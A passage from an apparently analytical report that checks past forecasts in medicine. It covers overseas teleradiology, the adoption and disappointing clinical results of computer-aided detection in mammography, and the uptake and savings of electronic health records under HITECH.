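Britain, by comparison, had light licensing rules for radiologists from elsewhere in the European Union, whose qualifications its regulators accepted almost automatically. In 2004 the National Health Service gave the company Alliance Medical a five-year contract, worth £95 million, to take and read MRI scans. Alliance at first sent much of the reading to radiologists in other EU countries, many of them in Belgium. Reports came late, and Belgian terms differed enough from British ones to cause misunderstandings, so Alliance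 moved much of the work back to English-speaking readers.

### What happened

Teleradiology spread, but most American scans were still read in the United States. Two-thirds of American practices used it by 2003, up from 58% four years earlier, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In early 2019 Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues surveyed members of the American College of Radiology for *The Current State of Teleradiology Across the United States* (2019). Of 731 radiologists whose main job was not teleradiology, 85.6% had read scans from another site within the past ten years, and for a quarter remote reading made up most of their work. Far more read remotely for their own organisation (84.4%) than for an outside one (45.7%), and fewer than half read for rural areas. The survey shows that remote reading had become ordinary work for American radiologists, but it could not count foreign readers because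 the College's members are overwhelmingly American.

The pandemic led many radiologists to work from home. Nearly 40% of radiologists in a 2021 workforce survey worked remotely, according to RSNA's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology*.

Figures for reading abroad are older and sparser. In 2006 Levy and Yu counted about 15 Indian radiologists reading American images. Wipro had forecast 500, more than thirty times as many. Levy and Yu also found that a scan sent overseas usually went to an American radiologist living there. Diagnostic Imaging suggested that most or all of the work Wipro still did for its American hospitals was probably building three-dimensional pictures from scans, which technicians do in the United States.

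Medicare later made its position explicit by adding to its manual the example of a radiologist in India whose work it would not pay for. Nighthawk responded by buying American companies, including Radlinx, the country's third-largest teleradiology firm, which it bought for $53 million, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific*. Within the United States, Medicare relaxed its rules and began allowing practices to bill their local Medicare office for scans read in another state. The lawyer Thomas Greeson said this removed the biggest obstacle to interstate reading, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The same networks served both kinds of reading, so technology cannot explain why the interstate market opened and the overseas market stayed small.

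Payment restrictions do not seem to be the only barrier to large-scale offshoring, though some people in the business still think they are. In an online exchange between practice managers, *$3.1M FCA Settlement Agreement Reminds That Final Radiology Reports Should Be Real* (Smith and Strauch, 2024), David Smith wrote that nothing except the Medicare and Medicaid restrictions stood in the way. But in 2003 nighthawk companies estimated that about 80% of their work did not involve Medicare, so Medicare's rule did not stop them from sending that work to foreign offices. Licensing, insurance and the supply of qualified readers applied to that work too.

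The settlement that prompted the exchange concerned a loophole Thrall had described in 2004, when he warned that foreign-trained radiologists might read the scans and a certified American sign the reports. He said that someone "surely" would try it. An American teleradiology group later paid $3.1 million to settle federal claims that it had billed for work done entirely abroad. It admitted that it had not made sure its American radiologists adequately reviewed drafts by contractors in India, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Legal versions of the practice continue. Seal wrote *Why Preliminary Reads Exist* (2026) for a vendor that had supplied offshore preliminary readings to more than 20 clients over 12 years, with the client's own radiologist signing every final report.

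American radiologists did not lose their jobs to radiologists abroad. The American College of Radiology put their number at about 27,000 in the mid-2000s. In 2022 it used lists of 30,440 members and 13,015 nonmembers for a workforce survey, according to *The Current Status of Remote Work Among Radiologists in the United States* (Dibble, Rubin and Parikh, 2024). The lists probably include trainees and some retired doctors, so they are a rough guide, but they don't suggest that the profession shrank, and employers now complain of a shortage. Pay is harder to trace. Medicare's fees to physicians have fallen 33% since 2000 after inflation, according to Radiology Business' *ACR says Medicare physician payments are unsustainable, urges congressional action*, but these fees are per service, so a radiologist who reads more scans can still earn more.

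Even a shortage of radiologists has not moved the reading of American scans abroad. In September 2025 members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would bring more foreign-born doctors to the United States rather than send scans overseas, Radiology Business (2025) reported. Radiologists who trained abroad can now qualify by a more flexible route than before 2022, but it still takes four years in an American department, according to the American College of Radiology's *The 2026 ACR/RBMA Workforce Survey*.

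### Competition from across the country

The larger change took place inside the United States. By 2005 at least 1,000 hospitals, about a fifth of the total, were buying night readings from specialist companies, the first of which had opened only in 2001. Brice reported in 2003 that some of these companies also wanted to sell final daytime reports, because those paid better. A practice that had hired a company for night readings could therefore find itself competing with that company for daytime work.

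Teleradiology companies grew and merged. Virtual Radiologic Consultants had 18 radiologists in 2003. Now called vRad, it is the largest teleradiology platform in the United States and belongs to Radiology Partners. In August 2026, Radiology Partners agreed to buy Everlight Radiology, which reads scans for hospitals in Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. After the purchase, radiologists will still read only where they hold licences and credentials, according to Imaging Technology News' *Radiology Partners Acquires Everlight Radiology* (2026). Employers now also compete for remote radiologists, and groups owned by private equity are more likely than others to offer remote jobs, as Radiology Business' *Remote roles more common with PE-backed groups* (2026) reports.

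Thrall came closest to foreseeing this. He dismissed the threat from India, but warned that hospital administrators might start to treat the reading of scans as a commodity, that radiologists would lose bargaining power once coverage was easy to buy, and that entrepreneurs might take control of the service. Wachter foresaw much of the process, expecting outsourcing to start with unwanted night work and spread from there. He pointed out that it would be awkward to argue that a remote radiologist was competent at 2 a.m. but not at 2 p.m. By 2019, 91.3% of the remote readers in Rosenkrantz's survey were working during ordinary weekday hours. Wachter also predicted that physicians would use licensing and reimbursement to protect themselves, but he underestimated how well this would keep the work from moving abroad.

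Levy and Goelman were right on the main question, that foreign radiologists would not take over the reading, and they gave reasons that others could check. Blinder was also an economist, so training in economics does not explain their success. He sorted occupations by whether the work could be delivered electronically, which is a good basis for forecasting what is technically possible. Levy interviewed radiologists and watched them work, then asked who would be allowed to read a scan, who would insure the reader and who would save money. Thrall knew most of that from running a department. The outsiders who expected rapid change had reasoned mainly by analogy with call centres.

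Levy's forecast about automation was less accurate. At a meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in the mid-2000s, he said that computer-aided detection threatened American radiologists more than foreign competition did, and compared it to the cash machines that had reduced the need for bank tellers. He thought it could have a similar effect in five to eight years. Radiologists were still in short supply long after that.

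## Did computer-aided detection improve mammography as its developers expected?

Levy's comparison of CAD to the cash machine revived an old forecast. In 1960 the American radiologist Lee Lusted proposed that a machine could scan chest films and separate the normal ones from the abnormal, leaving radiologists free to study the abnormal ones. Radiologists had reason to want help, because over the previous decade L. Henry Garland, a radiologist in California, had found that experienced colleagues missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time.

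In the 1960s Gwilym Lodwick, who later predicted that film would disappear sooner than it did, used a computer to calculate a patient's likely diagnosis or outcome. A radiologist first looked at the film and coded what it showed, such as the size and edge of a tumour. Other researchers wanted the computer to examine the film as well. Doi (2007), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging*, recalls that the general assumption at the time was that computers could replace radiologists in finding abnormalities. Doi blames the failure of these attempts on weak computers, a shortage of digital images and expectations that were far too high. R. L. Engle, who had spent 30 years on similar programs for blood diseases, concluded that researchers "should stop trying to make computers act like diagnosticians".

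### The Chicago group's second opinion

Kunio Doi's group at the University of Chicago took up the subject again in the early 1980s. The group thought digital image archives (PACS) might save hospitals money but would do little to improve radiologists' diagnoses, so it looked for a way to use digital images in diagnosis itself. It also gave the computer a smaller role. A radiologist would read the image, look at the places the software had marked, and make the final decision. The software could then be much worse than a radiologist and still help, as long as it caught some cancers the radiologist missed and its mistakes were easy to dismiss.

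The developers' program for mammograms looked for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. It found about 85% of the clusters but also put an average of four false marks on each mammogram, so the group doubted that anyone could use it. Yet in a test that Heang-Ping Chan and colleagues published in 1990, radiologists found significantly more clusters with the program than without it, which surprised and encouraged the developers. In 1993 the group licensed the technology to a company and invited 118 breast radiologists to bring their own cases to a conference and try it.

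Doi's 2007 review contains the group's forecasts, none of which have dates. CAD for mammograms was already in routine use, and Doi expected many more programs to follow, bundled into packages inside PACS. A chest package would search every chest image, whatever the reason for taking it, for lung nodules, broken vertebrae, an enlarged heart and changes since the last image. Other software would find old cases that resembled a new one. Doi did not predict that CAD would replace radiologists and thought the accuracy this required would be extremely difficult to reach. Other insiders were less sure. Audiences at two conferences in 2002 split about evenly when they voted on whether CAD would become automated diagnosis within 50 years, or by 2052.

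Doi also explains that the group had decided to consider its work a success once hospitals in many countries were using CAD every day. This criterion measures adoption, so software can meet it without helping patients.

### How a classic system works

The FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology in 1998. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a laser scanner turned each film into an image of about 6,000 by 6,000 pixels, and two programs then searched it in parallel. One looked for calcifications, defined as at least three bright spots above a set brightness. The other looked for masses, defined as larger objects with lines radiating from the centre and a characteristic change of brightness at the border. The system took about six minutes to process the four images of a standard examination.

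Most systems of that generation first suppressed the normal background, for example by making one copy of the image that enhanced spots of the right size and another that blurred them, and subtracting the second from the first. Whatever still stood out became a candidate. The software then measured features of each candidate, such as size, contrast and shape, which engineers had chosen by hand after studying how radiologists read images. A formula or a set of rules combined the measurements, and the software marked the candidates that passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold caught more cancers but also produced more false marks.

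The developers tuned these rules on very little data; R2's training set held only several hundred cases. Detection of calcifications still improved. Doi reports that the 1993 program found 87% of clusters with one false mark per image, while the latest commercial product was estimated to find 98% with one false mark in every four images.

Cancer is rare in screening, so even software with those figures makes far more false marks than true ones. Suppose that 1,000 women have mammograms of four images each, that five of the women have cancer, and that radiologists working alone would find four of the five cancers. If the software puts a false mark on every second image, it makes 2,000 false marks. Suppose also, generously, that it marks all five cancers on both images of the affected breast. That adds ten true marks, so about one mark in 200 is true. Only two of the ten point to the cancer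 that the radiologists would have missed, so about one mark in 1,000 is useful. Halving the false marks would improve this only to about one in 500.

If the same software were used on 1,000 women of whom 500 had cancer, it would still make about 2,000 false marks, but it would also make 1,000 true ones, so a third of all marks would be right. Developers had tested CAD on sets of mammograms that included many cancers because a test on ordinary screening cases would have needed an enormous number of women. Radiologists who did well in those tests had far more reason to take each mark seriously than they would have in a screening clinic.

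The radiologist also has to dismiss nearly all the false marks. If they wrongly act on just 1% of the 2,000, up to 20 healthy women come back for more tests for one extra cancer found. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows this happening with real readers. It used 120 old mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as negative, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. The software marked 82% of the cases without cancer. When 19 radiologists read the set with the software, they identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%.

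### Medicare pays for it

In 2001, three years after the FDA approved CAD, radiologists still used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Congress had by then required Medicare to cover CAD, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. Mun and colleagues describe the increase as a response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, which they attribute to low fees. Applied Radiology puts the payment at about $12 per study.

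*Why CAD is here to stay* (Applied Radiology, 2011) reports that 39% of screening mammograms were read with CAD in 2004 and 74% in 2008. An S-curve fitted to those two figures gives a share of about one in six for 2001. The true share was less than one in twenty, so the rise after Medicare began paying more was steeper than ordinary spread would suggest. Digital mammography was arriving in the same years, and it must have helped because clinics no longer had to scan film. But Mun and colleagues report that as late as 2021 American mammography was the only area in which insurers paid for such software, and that most CAD tools for other purposes had never left the research laboratory. Payment was therefore most likely the main constraint on adoption.

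Some doctors objected at the time. According to The Gray Sheet's *Promotion Of CAD's Economic Advantages Critiqued In J-NCI Editorial*, an editorial in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* warned that favourable payment might be spreading the devices despite inconclusive evidence. By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination for computer-aided detection, and many private insurers were paying more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the national cost at over $400 million a year.

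### What happened to screening

The early clinical evidence looked favourable. Doi lists six studies of between 8,682 and 115,571 women, and in all six, radiologists found more cancers with CAD. The gains ranged from 1.7% to 19.5%, but the largest study, with 60% of all the women, had the smallest gain. The average gain, weighted by study size, was about 6%.

Weeks after Doi's review appeared, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in ordinary American clinics in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Ridley expected it to shock the mammography community (*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*). The team had followed 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted CAD during that period. In 2011, Fenton and colleagues published *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*,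 a larger study of 90 facilities in seven states. Both studies used film mammograms. Lehman's group later examined digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009.

All three studies measured sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whose mammograms the radiologist flagged) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared).

| Study | Mammograms | Sensitivity, without and with CAD | Specificity, without and with CAD |
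|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, 2007: seven facilities before and after adopting CAD | 116,086 | 80.4% and 84.0% (not a significant difference) | 90.2% and 87.2% |
| Fenton's team, 2011: 90 facilities, of which 25 adopted CAD | 1.6 million | No significant change | 91.9% and 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015: readings with and without CAD | 625,625 | 87.3% and 85.3% (not a significant difference) | 91.4% and 91.6% (not a significant difference) |

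In the 2007 study, radiologists at the seven facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 after they began using CAD, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. The number of cancers they found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer. The 2011 study found a much smaller loss of specificity, with recalls rising from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to NEJM Clinician. Lehman's study found no extra recalls and no sign of a benefit, as radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD.

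Lehman's radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD, 1.2 cases per 1,000 women against 0.9 without it. In this condition the abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct. Some cases would become invasive, but the disease usually progresses slowly. CAD did not increase the detection of invasive cancer in any of the three studies. This pattern would be expected from software that is good at spotting calcium specks, which often accompany ductal carcinoma in situ.

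### The defence

Supporters of CAD immediately attacked the 2007 study. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* reports their complaints that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms, that different radiologists read with and without it, and that those using it may have been new to the software. A year later Matthew Gromet, head of breast imaging at a large practice in Charlotte, published a review of 231,221 mammograms in which CAD raised sensitivity and increased recalls only slightly. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* presented it as a rebuttal of the 2007 study.

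In Lehman's study, radiologists read four-fifths of the mammograms with CAD. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. Among the 107 of 271 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it comes from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder cases.

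Robert Nishikawa, who worked on CAD at the University of Chicago, raised a deeper objection at a 2011 conference, reported in AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011). He argued that comparing detection rates before and after adoption cannot reveal a benefit, even when there is one. Suppose that 100 new cancers appear each year, and that radiologists miss 20 of them but always find those a year later. They find 100 cancers a year, 80 new and 20 old. If CAD then halves the misses, they find 110 in the first year, 90 new and 20 old. In the second year only ten old cancers are left to find, so the total returns to 100. Ten women a year still learn of their cancer a year sooner, but the detection rate no longer shows this gain.

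The objection applies to sensitivity too. Lehman's group followed each woman for twelve months or until her next screening, whichever came first, so a cancer found at the next screening did not count as missed. Levman (2013) also argued that comparing a group whose mammograms were read with CAD to a control group understates CAD's benefit.

Nishikawa preferred studies in which a radiologist reads each mammogram alone, records a verdict, and then reads it again with the CAD marks. In seven such studies, sensitivity rose by an average of 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. He acknowledged that radiologists who know a second look is coming may hurry the first. He said researchers should instead measure whether the cancers found were smaller and at an earlier stage. Fenton's team had done this by the time he spoke or very soon afterwards. In their 2011 study, the invasive cancers found at facilities with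 CAD were no smaller, no less advanced and no less likely to have reached the lymph nodes. This is the strongest evidence against CAD in the dispute, because Nishikawa's arithmetic cannot account for it.

The best evidence in CAD's favour comes from England, where two people normally read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial with 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and recalled 3.9% of the women, while two readers found 87.7% and recalled 3.4%. CAD could therefore stand in for a second reader, roughly as Doi had imagined. The trial did not compare CAD with a single unaided reader, the usual alternative in the United States. But two readers generally find more small cancers than one, so the result suggests that a careful reader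 can gain something from CAD's marks, although American clinics did not reproduce that gain.

### Why the marks helped so little

In 2018 Ajay Kohli and Saurabh Jha published *Why CAD Failed in Mammography* in a leading radiology journal. Few of their colleagues would have disputed that CAD had failed, but they disagreed more about why.

Some blamed the radiologists who used the software, and *In CAD We Trust* (Yeager, 2012) described research on how to make them more comfortable with it. Distrust probably did reduce the software's effect. Lehman and colleagues cite a large study of digital mammograms in which its marks hardly influenced readers. But perhaps one mark in a thousand leads a radiologist to a cancer that would otherwise have been missed, so it is reasonable for radiologists to learn to ignore the marks. Training can't do much to change that while the software makes so many of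 them.

Other radiologists seem to have wrongly taken the lack of a mark as a sign that a visible mass was harmless. In an experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible, uncalcified lesion abnormal when CAD had left it unmarked. The software was weak at detecting masses. In the set of old negative mammograms, it marked both visible calcification clusters but only 16 of the 41 visible opacities. Doi had foreseen this danger and suggested that radiologists form an opinion before looking at the marks. He conceded that this would take longer, and a busy clinic that earned a few extra dollars per examination had little reason to spend the time.

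Clinics earned the fee for using CAD whether or not it helped, so neither they nor the manufacturers had much reason to run large trials. In an editorial published with the 2011 study, the statistician Donald Berry argued that developers should improve CAD in experiments rather than on millions of women, according to The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small*.

### Right about use, wrong about benefit

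Doi recalls that some computer scientists said early on that CAD would not work, and writes that events proved them completely wrong. He cites its use in hospitals as evidence. The critics were wrong if they meant that radiologists would not use the software, but American studies published over the next eight years came close to proving them right if they meant that it would not improve screening. Both sides could claim to be right because nobody had defined success beforehand.

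The developers correctly forecast that the software would be adopted for mammograms, though payment brought about adoption faster than the software's merits would have. Their forecast of its benefits, which they based on the laboratory results, was wrong for American practice. Judged on adoption alone, the Chicago group would rank among the most accurate forecasters in radiology.

Even the adoption forecast was too broad. *Computer-aided detection and diagnosis at the start of the third millennium*, a review from the early 2000s, predicted that computer-aided diagnosis would be "routinely applied to medical images", without limiting this to one organ. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) still expected CAD to become increasingly important in finding breast cancer, though they wanted developers to design it more carefully. Doi's chest packages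 were still not in routine use by 2021. The idea of using a computer as a second reader fared better than that generation of software, since deep-learning programs later raised cancer detection in a large Swedish trial.

AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD* reported that Fenton asked Congress in 2015 to end the Medicare payment for CAD. Researchers who counted the clinics using CAD had thought that years of unfavourable studies might reduce its use, but that forecast was also wrong. According to Radiology Business, 91.4% of American facilities with digital mammography used CAD in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016.

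## Did electronic health records arrive and pay off as forecast?

A payment of a few dollars per mammogram had made CAD routine in American clinics. In 2009 Congress tried the same approach on a far larger scale, offering hospitals and doctors up to $27 billion to use EHRs. By then insiders had been predicting for almost half a century when medicine would be computerised.

### Target dates from 1962 to 2004

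Vladimir Zworykin, an engineer who helped invent television, published a paper in 1962 imagining a visit to his family physician in 2012. Ackerman (2000) returned to it in *Electronics and Health Care Revisited* and wrote that American medicine, which in 1962 had mostly consisted of doctors working alone, had since become industrialised. That matters for the adoption of electronic records because a large organisation can buy a computer system and tell its staff to use it, while a doctor working alone has to pay for it and learn it between patients.

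William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, made the best-known forecast in *Medicine and the Computer* (1970). He expected that by 2000 computers would matter mainly by augmenting the physician's intellectual functions and, in some cases, "largely replacing" them. He also warned of social costs: psychological, organisational, legal, economic and technical.

About halfway through the forecast period, Schwartz reviewed the forecast with Patil and Szolovits, two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians. The flow charts and decision analysis of the 1960s had proved almost useless outside very narrow problems. In the 1970s researchers wrote programs such as MYCIN, which chained together if-then rules about infections, but the rules interfered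 with one another as their number grew. Another program, INTERNIST, compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases. Such programs worked poorly when a disease changed over time or altered the signs of another. Newer programs reasoned about causes, but were too slow to be practical if they examined every case in detail.

The three men still thought it possible that by 2000 "a range of programs will be available" that could greatly assist physicians, and highly unlikely that this would happen much sooner. The date was unchanged, but the earlier forecast was of a new role for computers in medicine. The new one was only that some programs would be available, which is a forecast of capability rather than adoption. All the obstacles they described were in the programs. They did not discuss who would enter patients' details into the computer, although a program can't use a record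 kept on paper.

In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, called for paperless records within ten years. In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a national effort to put electronic health records in place, also within ten years. *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians* (Ford, Menachemi and Phillips, 2006) reports both goals and treats Bush's as universal adoption by 2014, whereas Nextgov's *Study: EHR adoption will miss goal* (2006) described it as records for "most Americans". The score for Bush's goal depends on which version is used. It is fair to compare either goal with the outcome, but a miss does not prove bad forecasting, because an official may set a goal to hurry people along without believing they will meet it.

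### Why insiders thought medicine lagged

Early developers liked to call medical software a simple matter of programming, a phrase that later became a standing joke among them. By the 1980s they needed to explain the delay. Kaplan (1987), in *The Medical Computing "Lag"*, described how researchers had envisioned the benefits of computers from the early days and deplored medicine's failure to take full advantage of them. They and others had blamed many difficulties. Kaplan cites articles on the cost of medical technology, the management of new systems and why systems fail, as well as a 1981 article titled "Why do physicians resist computers?"

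Calling the delay a lag assumes that the technology was ready and that doctors were holding it up. In surveys, doctors gave their own reasons. In *Why doctors don't use computers*, which covered 644 practising physicians as well as residents and students, respondents recognised that computers could improve care, but they worried about more control by government and hospitals, threats to privacy, and legal and ethical problems. In *If electronic medical records are so great*, a 2002 survey of family physicians, the major concerns were data entry, cost, security and confidentiality, and both users and nonusers thought the systems were too expensive. *Barriers to the acceptance of electronic medical records by physicians*, a systematic review, found that physicians most often named money, technical trouble and time as obstacles.

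Ford and colleagues added an economic reason. A doctor in a small practice paid for the system, but the savings from better care mostly went to insurers. Many early vendors had also gone out of business or were close to it. Without a common data standard, a practice whose vendor failed could lose the money it had spent building its records.

### The one formal forecast

Ford and colleagues asked when doctors in practices of ten or fewer would stop using paper. Nearly 60% of American physicians worked in such practices, and experts expected them to adopt last. The forecasters used the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of consumer goods. It can be written as

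dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. In each period the holdouts adopt at the rate p + qF. The coefficient p, for innovation, covers adoption that does not depend on what other people have done, for instance because of advertising or a government rule. The coefficient q, for imitation, is multiplied by F, so it matters more as more colleagues adopt.

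Suppose, to invent figures, that p is 0.01 and q is 0.3. At the start about 1% of potential adopters buy the product each year. Once half have it, the rest adopt at 0.01 + 0.15, or 16% a year, which adds eight percentage points to the total. Growth is fastest at time

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

which here comes to 11 years. If q is smaller than p, growth is fastest at the start and the curve has no S shape.

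Ford's team had data for only three years. It used one survey each for 2001 and 2002, and averaged four surveys for 2003 to get 18.3%. A computer then searched for values of p and q that put the curve within half a percentage point of the survey figure in every year. The resulting curve implied that less than 1% of these doctors had used EHRs in 1991, matching the Institute of Medicine's finding, and it levelled off around 2024. The team repeated the search with one standard deviation added to each survey figure, and again with one subtracted. The three curves reached 95%, 90% and 87%. The team concluded that universal adoption would take more than twice as long as Bush wanted.

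They also used the curves to advise the government. The optimistic curve had a slightly lower p and a markedly higher q than the others, so they inferred that influence among colleagues speeds adoption far more than outside pressure does. They recommended training doctors to use EHRs in medical school and teaching them one to one in their practices. But they had made the optimistic curve by adding the standard deviation to the adoption figures, and it rose from 0.75 points for 2001 to about 1.8 for the next two years. Adding it made growth steeper as well as higher, and a steeper start requires a higher q. The difference between the curves therefore came from how they were built and is not evidence about what persuades doctors.

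The forecast came with good warnings. Ford's team wrote that EHRs require a practice to redesign everyone's job, as factories had to when they adopted electric motors, and that such technologies spread slowly and don't raise productivity immediately. They noted that governments in Western Europe had subsidised EHRs and achieved wide use. They also wrote that adoption might jump instead of following an S-curve, and that the model's parameters, p and q, were unlikely to change without significant incentives.

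### What the HITECH payments changed

Congress supplied the incentives in February 2009, in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act. Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014) describe the rules for hospitals in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. A hospital had to own a certified system and show "meaningful use" of it, for example by having staff enter medication orders by computer for more than 30% of patients taking medicines. It then received a payment based on its patient numbers, followed by 75%, 50% and 25% of that sum in later years. From October 2014, Medicare cut its rates for hospitals that did not comply. Physicians could collect up to $44,000 from Medicare or $65,000 from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, but these payments covered only part of the cost, according to Ford,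 Mennemeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of HITECH Subsidy Payments on the Rate of Adoption*.

Hospitals adopted EHRs quickly after that. The share with at least a basic EHR rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, and more than 99% had a certified system by 2024, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*.

The starting figure of 9% makes the change look larger than it was. It came from a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that counted a hospital as having an EHR only if it had all ten functions on a list. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) reanalyzed the same survey and found that the average hospital already had 5.8 of the ten functions, and that the most common number was eight. In a separate survey that year, 73% of hospitals reported having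 at least part of an EHR in place. Officials and newspapers often left out the definition, so readers could easily conclude that 91% of hospitals still worked entirely on paper.

Two teams tried to separate the effect of the payments from growth that would have happened anyway. One, Julia Adler-Milstein, then at the University of Michigan, and Ashish Jha, compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterward, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly gain rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If adoption at eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by the same amount as at ineligible ones, the payments added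 about 7.8 points a year.

Dranove's team found a smaller effect. The share of independent hospitals that had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, computerised ordering or physicians' notes, rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. The team estimated that without the payments it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, so HITECH sped adoption up by about two years. Most of the money went to hospitals that already had the software or would have bought it anyway, so each additional adoption cost $48 million, while an advanced system generally cost upwards of $10 million. The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because Dranove's data stop in the first year that hospitals could be paid and the measure is easier to meet. Both teams found that the payments sped adoption up.

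The evidence is weaker for doctors' offices. At a conference in 2014, Ford and his colleagues reported that the subsidies had encouraged adoption, though unevenly. *Impact of the HITECH Act on physicians' adoption of electronic health records* (Mennemeyer, Menachemi and colleagues, 2015), which they published a year later, was more sceptical. They fitted Bass curves to data from 2001 to 2013 and found that adoption was at most seven percentage points higher than expected without the payments. The difference was not statistically significant, and under other assumptions it shrank or turned negative. They concluded that doctors had mostly copied their peers or responded to mandates. A Bass curve can't always distinguish between the two, because a rule that pushes many doctors to act at once can look just like imitation.

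Federal incentive payments probably had less effect on office-based practices than on hospitals. Everson and colleagues report that 98% of eligible hospitals took part in the program and received $21.8 billion, an average of $3.3 million each. Among eligible office-based providers, 60% took part and received $16.2 billion, with physicians averaging $31,000.

By 2014 more than 75% of ambulatory physicians had certified systems, according to *Friends of ASTP 2025 Talking Points* (2025), a lobbying sheet from AMIA, the medical informatics association. Adoption among office-based physicians was "nearly ubiquitous" in 2024, according to *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008-2024*, the last formal report on the subject from ONC, the federal health IT office.

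Ford later co-wrote *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, which applied the Bass model to hospitals using an industry scale that runs from stage 0 to stage 7. At stage 4, staff enter orders by computer and software supports their decisions with evidence-based protocols. At stage 7, the hospital no longer uses paper charts. The scale gives a rough way to score the two oldest dates.

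| Forecast or goal | Due | What happened | Date error, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 1970: computers extend the physician's intellect | 2000 | Fewer than 4% of hospitals at stage 4 or above in 2006, about 38% in 2012 and 68% in 2014 | About +13, on a generous reading |
| Institute of Medicine, 1991 (goal): paperless records | 2001 | Few hospitals at stage 7 by 2014 | More than +13 |
| Bush, 2004 (goal): records for most Americans | 2014 | Most hospitals and most office doctors had certified systems in 2014 | About 0 |
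| Bush, read as universal adoption | 2014 | Hospitals close to universal from 2018, offices by 2024 | +4 to +10 |
| Ford and colleagues, 2006: 87 to 95% of doctors in small practices | 2024 | Nearly all office-based physicians by 2024 | About 0 |

This reading of Schwartz is generous, because checking an order against a protocol is much less than he had in mind. Ford's score also makes the method look a little better than it is. The federal figures cover all office-based doctors, and the forecast assumed that conditions would not change, yet the government then spent $16.2 billion changing them. Still, a curve fitted to three years of surveys came closer than most of the forecasts about film that gave a date, and the people who fitted it had no product to sell or policy to defend.

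### The savings

In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a research institute in California, published *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* They estimated that electronic health records (EHRs) could eventually save more than $81 billion a year through greater efficiency and safety, when the United States was spending about $2 trillion a year on health. The estimate assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors would adopt EHRs over 15 years and change how they worked to make use of them. Companies that sold such systems, including General Electric and Cerner, helped pay for the research. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office objected that RAND had estimated the potential effect of EHRs rather than the likely effect.

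In 2013, RAND researchers Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones returned to the question in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology*. They wrote that annual health spending had grown to about $2.8 trillion since the first estimate. They attributed the unfulfilled promises to slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals and doctors who had not reorganised their work. Lemke had identified the last of these problems with PACS.

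Total spending is a poor test, since it would have risen with or without EHRs. Comparisons between hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues summarise, are better. One review found that more than 90% of studies reported some positive outcome from EHRs, but that count doesn't measure the size of the benefit. The savings were at best modest next to the cost of installation, and the improvements in quality were often small or limited to particular circumstances.

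RAND's forecast was conditional, so its defenders can say that nobody has tested it. By 2024 the country had met the condition about adoption, so only the conditions about reorganising work and exchanging data could still explain why the savings had not appeared. Ford's team had warned about both seven years before Kellermann and Jones wrote.

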